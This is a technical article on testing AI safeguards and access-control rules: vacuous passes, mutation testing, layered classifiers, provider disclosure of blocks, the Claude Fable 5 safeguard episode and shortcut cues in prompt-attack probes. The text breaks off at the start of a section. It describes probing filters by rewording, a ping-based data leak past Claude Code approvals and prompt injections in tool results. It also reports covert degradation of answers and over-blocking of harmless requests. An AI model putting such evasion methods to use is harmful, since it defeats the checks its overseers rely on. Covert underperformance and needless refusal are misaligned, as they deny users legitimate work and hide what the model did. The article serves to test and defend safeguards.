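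Cerbos, another policy engine, is less specific. According to Cerbos' *Debugging authorization decisions*, it names the policy behind a decision on request. But a Cerbos policy can contain several rules, so the policy's name doesn't show which rule decided. The same page lists five common causes of an unexpected denial, and only one is a rule that explicitly denied the action. The others are a missing policy, a missing import of role definitions, a false condition and a role that matched no rule. Any of these four could make a test that expects a denial pass by accident.

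The most thorough everyday example is the test suite for the OWASP Core Rule Set, a public collection of rules for web application firewalls, which inspect traffic to a website and block likely attacks. A test can list by number the rules that must fire and those that must not, and it can also require that one rule fire and no others. *Go-FTW*, the guide to the project's test program, gives an example in which a request containing a database attack must trigger rule 942100 and a harmless request to the same page must not. The guide also shows a run of 2,354 tests that took about 19 seconds, so checking which rule fired needn't make testing slow.

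Core Rule Set's *Testing the Rule Set* asks contributors to write positive and negative tests for each new rule. It instructs anyone running the full set on their own server to switch the firewall to a mode that records matches but blocks nothing, so the tests depend on the firewall's log of which rules fired.

The test program also has a "cloud mode" for firewalls whose logs the tester can't read. In this mode, the result of each test depends only on whether the firewall returned a blocking code, so a test can pass even if a rule other than the one being tested blocked the request. Testers who buy a firewall or policy engine as a service should therefore ask whether they will be able to see which rule decided.

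### What an engine for AI agents reports

AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (March 2026) announced the full release of a policy engine for AI agents. The engine applies Cedar rules to an agent's tool calls at a gateway outside the agent's code, so the model's output can't override the rules.

AWS's tutorial *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* uses a single rule, which permits refunds under $1,000. The reader then requests refunds of $500 and $2,000, and should see the first succeed and the second fail. The tutorial attributes the denial to the $2,000 request exceeding the limit.

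In *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy*, Kanno (2025) ran a version of this test on the preview release and looked up the engine's record of the $2,000 request. The decision was "DENY", the list of deciding policies was empty, and the stated reason was that there were "no determining policies". The denial came from default deny, as in the first version of the shop's rules.

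The tutorial's limit stops large refunds as long as no other rule permits them. The two requests also work as a paired test, because if someone had misspelt the tool's name in the rule, the engine would have denied the $500 refund too. But the pair can't show whether the limit would still hold if someone added a broader permission. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* also assumes that no broader permission exists. In its example, one rule permits refunds under $500 and another forbids refunds on old orders, and AWS writes that a request over $500 "will always be denied". This is true of those two rules, but it would stop being true if someone added a permission with no limit.

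AgentCore does report the deciding rule, but not always in the gateway's ordinary logs. When the engine was set to record its decisions without enforcing them, those logs looked alike for the two refunds. Only the trace, a more detailed record of each request, showed that the engine would have denied one of them. When Kanno had the engine enforce its decisions, the ordinary log included the reason for the denial.

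A test script also has to check the response it gets. The script in AWS's *QuickStart* prints "Expected: DENY" above the response to the $2,000 request, then prints that testing is complete whatever the response was. In Kanno's run, the $2,000 refund went through and the script still ended with a tick. The script is a demonstration, and readers have to compare the response with the expected result themselves. If a company copied it into its automatic tests, those tests would not detect a wrong response.

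AgentCore can also try out a single rule on live traffic while the others stay in force. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes two counts for each trial rule, one of the requests the rule matched and one of the decisions it would have changed. If the second count stays at zero, AWS says, turning on the rule won't block current traffic, but the rule may still be needed. If the shop tried out its refund limit before adding the senior permission, every $900 request would count as a match and none as a change, because default deny was already blocking them. A shop that looked only at the second count might decide that it didn't need the limit.

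Once a rule is in force, the company can watch how often it decides real requests. AWS provides a dashboard that shows how many requests each policy has allowed and denied. If a refund limit hasn't denied anything in six months, it may be broken, or agents may not have asked for too much, so it is worth testing.

### Checks that pass because nothing happened

Even a well-written check can pass without showing anything if the situation it covers never arises. Hardware verification engineers call this a vacuous pass. They use model checking, in which software examines every possible sequence of states in a design and reports whether a property always holds. For example, the property "every request gets a reply" holds in any design where a fault stops all requests from arriving.

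Beer, Ben-David and colleagues at IBM reported in *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in Temporal Model Checking* (2001) that about 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first runs on a new hardware design. In their experience, a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the assumptions about its surroundings. The 20% figure comes from one group's experience with hardware, so it is only a rough guide to how often tests of access rules might pass vacuously.

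Their method checks a second property, called a witness formula, alongside the original. Suppose a tester wants to verify that the engine denies every refund over $500. Writing G for "at every step", the property is

G (large refund requested → denied)

To get the witness formula, the tester replaces the part after the arrow with "false":

G (large refund requested → false)

An "if … then false" statement holds only when the "if" part never happens, so this formula means that nobody ever requests a large refund. If it also holds, the original property passed vacuously. If it fails, the model checker produces a counterexample, a sequence of steps in which an agent requests a large refund. Since the original property holds, the engine denies that refund, so the tester has a concrete example of the property holding non-vacuously.

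This witness doesn't distinguish the refund limit from default deny, since either would produce the denial. The tester can add a stricter one:

G (the refund limit is not a deciding rule)

This formula should fail. If it holds, the refund limit never decides anything. A tester without a model checker can get similar information by counting, for each rule, the tests in which the engine reported it as a deciding rule. If the count is zero, the tests don't show whether the rule works.

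Vacuous passes are a particular risk when testers work through the agent instead of sending requests to the engine themselves. If the rules would always deny a tool, AgentCore leaves it out of the list the agent sees. A tester who tells the agent to misuse that tool will see no harm, but the agent may never have sent a request for the engine to evaluate. The tester can avoid this by sending the tool call straight to the gateway, as AWS's tutorial does.

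A rule can also be vacuous because of how someone wrote it. AWS gives the example of a permission for customers whose tier is both "Gold" and "Platinum", where the author meant "or". No customer can meet that condition, so the rule never applies. Tests that check whether the engine refuses an oversized refund or a customer with no tier would still pass. Only a test that checks for an approval would fail.

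AWS's analysis tool finds such rules without running any requests. It turns each rule into a mathematical formula and checks whether anything can satisfy it. It also compares rules with each other. In another of AWS's examples, one rule permits refunds under $100 for gold customers and another forbids refunds under $500 for the same customers, so the first rule never has any effect.

The same tool can compare two versions of a rule set and report which actions have become easier to approve. If the shop had no separate refund limit, adding the senior permission would cause the comparison to flag refunds as "more permissive". The shop would then learn of the problem before any agent could use it.

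The analysis can't detect a rule that is consistent but wrong. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns that enforcing a policy doesn't establish that the policy captures what people intended. In one of its cases, the coding agent Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before running "ping". Attackers used ping to leak secrets through the address lookups it triggered. A rule-level test would have confirmed that the agent applied the ping exemption as written.

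### Planting faults in the rules

Deleting the refund limit to see whether a test fails is a small case of mutation testing. The tester makes many copies of the rules, called mutants, each with one deliberate fault, and runs the tests on all of them. A test suite detects a mutant if at least one test fails. Some mutants behave exactly like the original on every possible request, so no test of decisions can detect them, and the score leaves them out:

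mutation score = mutants detected / mutants that differ from the original

*A Fault Model and Mutation Testing of Access Control Policies* (Martin and Xie, 2007) applies mutation testing to access rules and uses it to study how well different kinds of test coverage predict which faults the tests will find.

The simplest kind is rule coverage, which requires that every rule apply in at least one test. Suppose the shop now has two rules. One permits support agents to issue refunds of any size, and the other is the refund limit. A tester has a support agent request a $400 refund, expecting approval, and a $9,000 refund, expecting denial. Both rules apply, so rule coverage is complete.

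| Planted fault | Found by the two tests? | A request that finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Refund limit deleted | yes | $9,000 from a support agent |
| Refund limit permits instead of forbidding | yes | $9,000 from a support agent |
| Support permission deleted | yes | $400 from a support agent |
| Limit raised from $500 to $5,000 | no | $900 from a support agent |
| "Over $500" changed to "$500 or more" | no | $500 from a support agent |
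| Permission extended to all agents | no | $400 from a marketing agent |

The two tests exercise every rule but find only three of the six faults, a mutation score of 50%. The $9,000 request triggers the refund limit whether the threshold is $500 or $5,000, so it can't show that the threshold is right.

Mistakes at the boundary are easy to make. In AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the stated requirement is "$500 or less", but the rule meant to enforce it permits only amounts below $500. Requests for $499 and $501 would both get the expected decision, so only a request for exactly $500 would reveal the mistake.

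Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is stricter than rule coverage. For every condition in a rule, the tests must show that changing that condition alone changes whether the rule applies. The support permission has two conditions, that the principal is a support agent and that the action is a refund. MC/DC therefore requires a refund request from someone who isn't a support agent and a non-refund request from a support agent.

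If the extra refund request from a marketing agent is for $400, it exposes the last fault in the table and raises the score to four out of six, or 67%. If it is for $9,000, it doesn't, because the refund limit denies the request whether or not marketing agents have permission. Cedar's list of deciding rules wouldn't reveal the fault either, since the permission didn't contribute to the denial. Separate safeguards can hide one another's failures in the same way.

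Xu and colleagues state that, to find a fault, a test request must reach the faulty part of the rules, make that part give a different result from the correct version, and carry the difference through to the final decision. The $9,000 request from the marketing agent meets the first two conditions but not the third. Rule coverage guarantees only that each rule applied once, which explains why it misses so many faults.

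Published mutation scores for these criteria seem to conflict. In early experiments with XACML rules, rule coverage scored 50% to 63.6% and MC/DC scored 97.7% to 100%. Later work found scores as low as 26% for rule coverage and 50% for MC/DC.

The results differ because researchers tested different rules. *Automated Strong Mutation Testing of XACML Policies* (Xu, Shrestha and Shen, 2020) used all the rule sets from the earlier literature and added new ones, and MC/DC scored poorly on several. Both results can be right, because MC/DC finds nearly every planted fault when a change in one rule usually shows up in the final decision, but misses many when other rules tend to mask the change. A company can't tell from the published averages which case its own rules resemble, so it has to plant faults in them and see how many MC/DC finds.

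In the same study, Xu and colleagues also generated tests directly from the mutants. For each mutant, they used a constraint solver to search for a request on which the mutant and the original give different decisions. If no such request exists, the mutant is equivalent to the original, and they excluded it. The resulting tests detected every remaining mutant, for a score of 100%.

That score follows from how the researchers built the tests, and it covers only the kinds of fault they planted. A person also has to supply the correct decision for each request from the shop's requirements. If the tester records the engine's current decisions as correct, any mistakes already in the rules will count as correct too. If nobody wrote a refund limit, no mutant will have a fault in it, and only someone who compares the rules with the requirements will notice that it is missing.

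### Correct rules and wrong attributes

An engine can apply the right rule correctly and still make a bad decision if the attributes in the request are wrong. AWS distinguishes between two sources for them. A customer's tier comes from a signed login token, which the model can't alter. The details of the tool call, such as an order's quantity, come from the model, which may generate false values or copy them from a malicious message.

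For some details, this doesn't matter much. If the model submits a request for $400 when the customer is owed $900, the engine approves $400 and the tool pays out $400. The engine checks the same amount that leaves the shop's account, so the limit holds even if the model's figure is wrong.

An order's date is different, because it describes something that has already happened. One of AWS's example rules forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order, and it reads the order date from the tool call. If the model supplies last week's date for a three-year-old order, the rule doesn't apply and the engine approves the refund. Every test of the 90-day limit could still pass, because testers normally supply the correct date. The shop can fix this by having its software look up the date in the order database. To check the fix, a tester can send a request with a false date and see whether the engine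 still denies it.

The model can also avoid a limit with requests that are all accurate. Cedar evaluates each request without reference to earlier ones, so an agent can refund $900 by making two requests for $450, and the refund limit works as written both times. If the shop wants to cap the total for each order, its software has to add up earlier refunds and include the sum in the request.

Some rules use an attribute supplied by a guard model. An example rule from AWS forbids a tool call if a classifier's confidence that a message is violent exceeds 0.7. If the classifier reacts to the word "kill", a request to kill a Python process could trigger this rule. The engine would correctly name the violence rule as the reason for the denial and report no errors, and the rule-level test would pass. The tester still has to run paired tests on the classifier to find out what affects its score.

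## Systems with several safeguards: finding which one acted

A policy engine can identify the rule behind a decision only if the request reaches it, and in many products other safeguards act first. Suppose the shop adds two classifiers to its customer-service agent. An input classifier either blocks each customer message or passes it to the model. The model may refuse the request. If it calls a tool instead, the policy engine checks the call. Finally, an output classifier checks the model's reply before the customer sees it.

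Any one of these layers can stop a harmful request that another misses. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this "defense in depth" and says that no single safeguard on its Claude Fable 5 model gives perfect protection. An end-to-end test sends in a message and checks only the final result, so it can show that the message was stopped but not which layer stopped it. If the input classifier blocks the message, the result is the same even when the other three layers are switched off.

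The same problem affects published refusal rates. In Jordan's tests, a classifier stopped some of the harmful StrongREJECT requests before Claude Opus 5 had finished replying, so the model's own refusal rate could be anywhere from 80.8% to 97.1%.

### How a strong layer hides a broken one

Suppose one layer catches 99% of harmful requests and the next catches 90%, and their mistakes are independent. Together they miss 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001, or 0.1%. If the second layer stops working, the miss rate rises tenfold to 1%. A tester who runs 100 harmful requests may not notice:

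| State of the system | Miss rate | Chance that 100 cases show no miss |
|---|---|---|
| Both layers work | 0.1% | 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90% |
| Second layer broken | 1% | 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% |
| First layer broken | 10% | 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.003% |

If the second layer were broken, the tester would need 299 cases for a 95% chance of seeing a miss. A single miss would still be weak evidence of a fault, because a fully working system would also show at least one miss in 26% of such tests.

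The test is weak because the first layer passes only about one harmful request in 100 on to the second. If the tester sends harmful requests straight to the second layer, three are enough to expose a complete failure. A layer that catches 90% would miss all three only once in 1,000 tries.

### When both layers make the same mistakes

The 0.1% figure depends on independence. In general, the combined miss rate is the first layer's miss rate times the share of those misses that the second layer also misses. If m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between misses,

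combined miss rate = m₁m₂ + ρ √( m₁(1 − m₁) m₂(1 − m₂) )

Out of 10,000 harmful requests, the first layer misses 100 and the second would miss 1,000 if it saw them all. The number that get past both layers depends on how much these two groups overlap.

| Correlation between misses | Requests missed by both | Combined miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | about 40 | 0.4% |
| 0.3 | 100 | 1% |

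Even a correlation of 0.1 between the layers' misses quadruples the number of harmful requests that get through. With these miss rates, the correlation can't go much above 0.3, where the second layer adds nothing.

One likely cause of correlated misses is that the safeguards learned the same shortcut. If two classifiers learned from data in which harmful requests nearly always contain alarming words, the question about the neighbour's tea could get past both. Attackers add to the problem, since rewording a request to get past the first layer may also remove the signs of harm that the second one uses.

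Two layers can also be connected so that nothing is blocked unless both flag it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, a probe on the model's activations screens all traffic for harmful cybersecurity requests and sends suspicious conversations to a separate language model. The decision to block combines that model's verdict with the probe's.

In a simplified version where both layers must flag a request, layers with catch rates of 99% and 90% would together catch 0.99 × 0.90 = 89.1%. Requiring both flags reduces false alarms. If each layer independently flags 2% of harmless requests, the system blocks 0.04% of them, compared with about 4% when either layer can block alone. But if the probe stops firing, the second model receives no requests to check. A tester therefore needs to know how the layers are connected before combining their scores.

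### Testing each layer with the others off

The most direct remedy is to run the same cases through each layer with the others switched off. This gives each layer's own catch rate and false-alarm rate. Recording the results case by case also shows which cases several layers miss.

Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench come close to this. The benchmark asks a model to exploit known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Anthropic first ran Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, with the safeguards off. It reached an average of 10.44 of the 16 milestones on the way to a full attack, or 10.75 when the test software prompted it to keep trying. Fable 5's classifiers, when turned on, flagged 407 of 410 runs. Since the model had attempted the work and done much of it without safeguards, neither inability nor its own refusals can explain the blocks. However,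 the classifiers took 27 turns on average to fire, and a test that recorded only "blocked" would not show how much the model had done by then.

In other cyber tests, Anthropic ran Fable 5 in a mode that blocked flagged requests completely. Normally, Fable 5 hands these requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which captured an average of 5.56 milestones on ExploitBench. With the handover on, a tester who looked only at the final result could mistake Opus 4.8's work for a failure of Fable 5's classifiers.

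This remedy is hard to apply because customers usually can't switch off a provider's safeguards, and an unprotected model may produce dangerous material that the tester has to contain. A trained refusal is also hard to switch off because it is part of the model. For some biology tests, Anthropic used a version of Mythos 5 without harmlessness training, but that version still showed some tendency to consider refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of tasks.

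Testing each safeguard separately also doesn't check its connection to the rest of the system. An output classifier can score perfectly when tested alone but do nothing in the product because a programmer forgot to send it the model's replies. The tester still needs some end-to-end cases to catch such mistakes.

### Recording every verdict after the first block

The second remedy keeps all the layers on and, after one blocks a request, still runs the later ones in the background. The user sees only the block, but the log records each layer's decision. This measures how much the layers overlap on real traffic without assuming that they are independent.

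The main drawbacks are extra computation and less privacy. The company has to generate replies that nobody will receive, then store them along with requests that may be harmful or private. It can reduce both problems by doing this for only a random sample. Even ordinary safety logs reduce privacy. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it required 30-day retention of all traffic on models of that class, partly to help find false positives, and promised to log all human access to the data.

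Testing agents takes extra care because a blocked tool call must not run. The policy engine can evaluate the call without executing it, but the agent's next step may depend on the call's result, so the tester has to simulate that result.

Some verdicts provide little evidence about whether a safeguard works, even when the log is complete. If the model refuses, the output classifier receives only the refusal and correctly labels it harmless. To find out whether the classifier would catch a dangerous reply, the tester has to give it one.

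### Sending each layer a case that only it should catch

With the third remedy, for each layer the tester writes a case that only that layer should stop. Suppose the shop's input classifier looks for threats and payment card numbers, and its output classifier looks for private addresses.

| Layer | Test case | Why the other layers should allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | A customer includes a made-up card number in a delivery question | The model can answer the question without repeating the number |
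| Trained refusal | A customer asks for a fake five-star review | It contains no threat, card number, address or tool call |
| Policy engine | A customer politely asks for a $900 refund | The request is harmless, but it exceeds the refund limit |
| Output classifier | A customer asks for a help page in which the tester has planted a fictional address | Only the reply contains the address |

These cases can run in the live product, and a handful each day would quickly reveal a layer that had stopped working. But they take a lot of work to write, and they reveal little about how well a layer handles ordinary attacks. They can also stop working when the product changes. If the model later starts declining large refunds, the third case will no longer reach the policy engine, but the customer will still see a refusal. The tester therefore has to check which layer acted, and that check depends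 on what the system reports.

### What providers disclose about a block

In September 2025, Anthropic told developers only that a classifier had stopped a reply. The response carried the stop reason "refusal" and no further message. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, its current guide, describes a response that also names a policy area and gives a short explanation. There are five named areas:

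| Category | What it covers | Charge for a block before any output |
|---|---|---|
| cyber | Possible cyber harm | no |
| bio | Possible biological harm | yes |
| frontier_llm | Help with developing competing AI models | yes |
| reasoning_extraction | Attempts to make the model reproduce its internal reasoning | yes |
| general_harms | Other parts of the usage policy | no |

Anthropic says it charges for blocks in the three categories where it measured "low volumes of false positives" as of September 2026. This implies it wasn't willing to say the same of the cyber and general categories. A filter that rarely fires could be wrong half the time and still produce few false positives, so a low volume doesn't necessarily mean a low rate.

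The category can be empty when a refusal fits none of the named areas. In a separate guide, Anthropic explains that classifier blocks and the model's own refusals share the same stop reason, and that the category identifies which classifier acted. A tester can therefore attribute a refusal marked "cyber" to a classifier, but shouldn't guess which layer produced a refusal with no category. Even a named category identifies only the subject area, not the cue.

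Developers can have a refused request retried automatically on another Claude model, and the response then lists each attempt. After one refusal, later requests in the same conversation may go straight to the replacement model for about an hour. A tester who sends 20 harmful messages in one conversation could therefore test Fable 5's classifiers with only the first message and the replacement model with the other 19. Turning off the automatic retry avoids this.

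According to Microsoft's 2025 documentation for its Azure OpenAI service, a blocked prompt returned an error, while a blocked reply ended with the finish reason "content_filter". The service also gave results by category, such as violence or self-harm, with a severity level. OpenAI's moderation service, a classifier that developers can call separately, returned a verdict and a score for each category.

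NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails is open-source software that places checks, called rails, around a model. As of 2025, it could return a log showing which rails had activated and which one had stopped the exchange. Developers could also choose which kinds of rail to run on each request, which made it much easier to test each kind separately. The log covered only rails that ran, so if an input rail stopped a message, the log couldn't show whether the output rails would have caught the reply.

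### The Claude Fable 5 episode

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. Anthropic sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and notified users. It said it had tuned the classifiers cautiously to release the model sooner, and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure counts blocks of every kind, so it doesn't show how many were mistakes.

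Complaints followed quickly. A news article, *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, describes a bug report about a session in the coding tool Claude Code where the user had typed only "hello!". Another user couldn't get help editing a résumé for a security job, and the immunologist Derya Unutmaz reported that the word "cancer" set off the biology filter.

These complaints may have different causes. Anthropic had said at launch that most biology and chemistry requests would go to Opus 4.8, so a filter that stopped questions about cancer was working roughly as intended. The résumé may have fallen within what Anthropic calls its "safety margin", a set of probably harmless requests that it deliberately blocks to avoid missing dangerous ones. Anthropic later listed security education and certifications among the uses that its cyber classifiers aren't meant to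 block, but said that the margin would still cause some such blocks. Neither explanation fits "hello!", which may have been blocked because of something in the instructions that Claude Code adds to a session.

A fourth safeguard caused more anger because users weren't told when it acted. It targeted requests for help with developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them. The software developer Willison (2026) quoted the original system card, which said that the safeguard would make Fable 5 less effective by changing the prompt, steering its activations or adjusting some of its weights, rather than hand these requests to another model.

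On June 10, the day after the launch, Anthropic reversed the decision. It told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Fortune reported the next day that flagged requests would now visibly go to Opus 4.8 and that developers using the API would get a reason for each refusal. Anthropic then rewrote that part of the system card and noted the change in its changelog.

Anthropic defended the hidden version in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can have a narrower target, which allowed the company to release the model quickly "with very few false positives". After the reversal, the company warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

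The argument about probing is sound because an attacker can run the same paired tests as an honest tester. If every block is visible, the attacker can change one phrase at a time until the request gets through. A broader filter makes this harder because small changes are no longer enough to get past it.

Such a filter can also flag harmless requests. That month, Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its cyber safeguards. The US government then imposed export controls on June 12, and Anthropic suspended the model until July 1. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests.

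Critics objected mainly to the secrecy. The Interconnects article *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use visible filters, even frustrating ones, but called the hidden safeguard the damaging part. Willison welcomed the reversal but said dropping this category of refusals entirely would be much better.

The critics have the stronger case on testing. Users can't report a false positive they don't know about, so nobody outside Anthropic could have checked its claim that there were very few. Hidden interference would also corrupt other people's measurements, because a researcher who got a poor answer from Fable 5 on a language model development task would probably have recorded it as a lack of ability. Secrecy also offers limited protection against a determined attacker, who could compare the quality of answers to slightly different requests, although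 this would take more runs than watching for a notice.

Anthropic narrowed the biology filter in August by rewriting the classifier's rules to describe permitted harmless uses in more detail. It said that starting with a very broad classifier had let it release Fable 5 weeks or months earlier than it otherwise could have. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the change cut biology blocks by about 85%, while work such as virology and toxicology remained restricted. If the mix of requests stayed about the same, most of the earlier blocks had stopped work that Anthropic was later willing to allow.

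## What a wrong cue costs when the inputs change

A tester who knows which safeguard acted and which cue triggered it can estimate how many mistakes the safeguard will make on inputs unlike those in the test. The simplest estimate requires knowing only how often the cue appears in harmful requests and how often it appears in harmless ones.

### The cost of a single cue

Suppose a guard blocks every request that contains the word "kill" and allows everything else. Let p be the share of harmful requests that contain the word, and q the share of harmless ones that do. The guard catches p of the harmful requests and correctly allows 1 − q of the harmless ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of those two shares, is

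balanced accuracy = (1 + p − q) / 2

| Where the guard runs | Harmful requests with the word | Harmless requests with the word | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's test | 95% | 5% | 95% |
| General chatbot | 40% | 30% | 55% |
| Coding assistant | 20% | 40% | 40% |

The guard scores below 50% in the last row, worse than a coin toss, because programmers use the word more often than people planning violence do.

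Real traffic is mostly harmless, so false alarms matter more than they do in the balanced figure. Suppose 1,000 out of a million requests are harmful. At the test's rates, the guard would catch 950 of them and block 49,950 harmless requests. At the chatbot's rates, it would catch 400 and block 299,700 harmless ones.

Most guards respond to more than one feature, so the loss is usually smaller. Suppose a guard follows the word on a random 30% of requests and judges harm with 95% accuracy on the rest. It still scores 95% in the test, but in the chatbot it scores 0.3 × 55% + 0.7 × 95% = 83%.

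Relying on a wrong cue doesn't change a guard's balanced accuracy as long as p − q stays the same. Some cues are stable because the harm can hardly occur without them. For example, a filter for leaked payment cards might look for 16 digits in a row. It doesn't check for fraud, but a leaked card number will nearly always contain the digits, so the filter will work well until the company adopts 16-digit order numbers. The mix of errors can also change while balanced accuracy stays the same. If p and q go from 95% and 5% to 90% and 0%, balanced accuracy is still 95%, but the guard now misses 10% of harmful requests instead of 5%.

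In deployment, q is much easier to measure than p. When harmful requests are rare, q is nearly equal to the share of all traffic that contains the cue, which a company can measure without labelling any requests. To estimate p, the company has to find and label enough harmful requests.

### Leaving out a whole dataset

Testers rarely know every cue that a guard uses, so they also need a way to measure the total loss. Leave-one-dataset-out testing (LODO) trains a classifier on all available datasets but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) applied LODO to probes that detect malicious prompts.

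Fomin collected about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets, 47% of them malicious. The prompts include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract a secret password, along with ordinary e-mails and instructions. The main probe used activations from the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B. For the LODO scores, Fomin merged two password datasets, leaving 17 datasets.

The usual method, cross-validation, pools all the prompts, splits them into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. Prompts from every dataset therefore appear in both training and testing. The table compares the two methods by AUC, called AUROC in earlier sections.

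| Model that supplied the activations | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, LODO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

For Llama, the share of malicious-harmless pairs that the probe ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. This problem did not show up on the official test sets that come with some of the datasets, where the Llama probe scored 0.997.

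The loss varied greatly between datasets. On Enron, a collection of ordinary business e-mails, accuracy fell from 99.2% to 82.6%, so the false alarm rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. On the SafeGuard dataset, accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. Results also depended on the model. With Llama, the probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in tool results, but with the smallest Qwen model it caught none.

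The ordinary scores are high partly because 11 of the 17 datasets have only one label, with six entirely malicious and five entirely harmless. Given the sizes and label shares that Fomin lists, a classifier that recognised the dataset and always gave its more common label would be right about 90% of the time without being able to detect attacks. Fomin trained a separate classifier to recognise the dataset from sparse autoencoder features, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing among 18 datasets.

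The probe must have learned something else as well, because it scored about 95% on test sets with similar numbers of both labels. The one-label datasets also don't explain the whole gap, since accuracy on five datasets with a real mixture of labels was still 12.5 points lower under LODO than under cross-validation.

These weaknesses in the data remain common. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (November 2026) trained its probes on harmful prompts from one dataset and harmless ones from another. It acknowledges that the probes may therefore have used differences in source, topic or phrasing.

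### Finding the features that depend on one dataset

To look for shortcuts, Fomin trained a probe on sparse autoencoder features, which are easier to interpret than raw activations. The probe gives each feature j a weight w_j. Fomin then retrained it without each dataset in turn and calculated the feature's retention:

r_j = min over i of [ w_j without dataset i / w_j with all datasets ]

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe. When the probe is retrained with one dataset left out, the weight stays near 1.9 for most choices of dataset but drops to 0.4 for one of them. The feature's retention is 0.4 / 2.0 = 0.2, which means that most of its apparent value came from that dataset. A negative retention means that the feature switched from being a sign of attack to being a sign of safety, or the reverse.

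Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By that rule, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts for Llama (28%), and 22 of 50 for Gemma (44%). The share depends heavily on the threshold. For Llama, it is 14% at a threshold of 0.3 and 56% at 0.7.

Of Llama's 14 shortcuts, eight were active about as often on malicious prompts as on harmless ones. The other six were much more active on malicious prompts, so a tester who looked only at when they fired would have taken them for good evidence of an attack. One of those six kept 3% of its weight when Fomin left out a single dataset.

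Low retention doesn't prove that a feature is an unintended cue, though. Nearly all the password attacks come from one dataset, Mosscap, so a feature that responds to attempts to extract a password may lose most of its weight when Mosscap is missing, even though a designer would want the probe to use it. Mosscap also contributed the most shortcuts of any dataset, with six.

Fomin also used retention to correct attributions. The ordinary attribution for a feature is its activation z_j times its weight. The corrected one is

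z_j × w_j × r_j

The correction lowers the score of a feature with an activation of 2, a weight of 3 and a retention of 0.1 from 6 to 0.6. A second feature, with an activation of 1, a weight of 2 and a retention of 0.95, falls only from 2 to 1.9, so it now ranks higher. The correction changed the 20 highest-ranked features for 98.1% of 1,000 prompts. The features that dropped out had an average retention of 0.265, and those that replaced them averaged 0.990. The formula penalises low retention, so this result was bound to occur. Fomin has not yet asked people to judge the new explanations, so it is unknown whether they are better.

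### Whether shortcuts cause the gap

To test whether the probes lost accuracy because they relied on shortcuts, Fomin removed all 14 shortcut features from the Llama probe. The average AUC on the mixed datasets went from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin attributes this to other features carrying much the same information, and writes, "we therefore do not claim shortcuts cause the gap."

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, describe the earlier result more strongly, as a finding that the shortcuts do not causally account for the gap. That is fair for the 14 features removed, but the experiment leaves the cause of the loss open. The autoencoder has 131,072 features, and if many of them help to identify the dataset, removing 14 would change little even if dataset recognition caused most of the loss.

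There are other plausible causes. A new dataset may contain a kind of attack that the probe has never seen. When Fomin left out both datasets of plain harmful requests together, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, so training on one had evidently helped with the other. The best threshold for raising an alarm also ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets, so a fixed threshold of 0.5 will lose some accuracy whatever cues the probe uses. The overall AUC under LODO compares scores from 17 separately trained probes, and differences in their scales may lower it a little.

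Fomin tried seven standard remedies. The table shows how much each changed the overall LODO result.

| Remedy | Change, in points |
|---|---|
| Switch off the 22 shortcut features (Gemma) | +0.7 |
| Train against a second network that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Balance malicious and harmless prompts within each dataset | 0.0 |
| Give small datasets somewhat more weight | −0.5 |
| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
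| Give small datasets much more weight | −1.0 |
| Remove the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |

The last row is the most informative. Removing the directions that identify a dataset raised accuracy on one set of e-mail injections by 21.4 points and lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4. Removing 16 random directions changed the result by only 0.02 points, so the directions that identify a dataset must also carry some information about attacks. When Tasawong and colleagues corrected WildGuard for keywords, the correction similarly removed good evidence along with bad.

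LODO therefore measures how much performance drops when the dataset changes, whatever the cause. To find out how much of the drop comes from a wrong cue, a tester has to change only the cue.

### Harmless prompts in a harmful form

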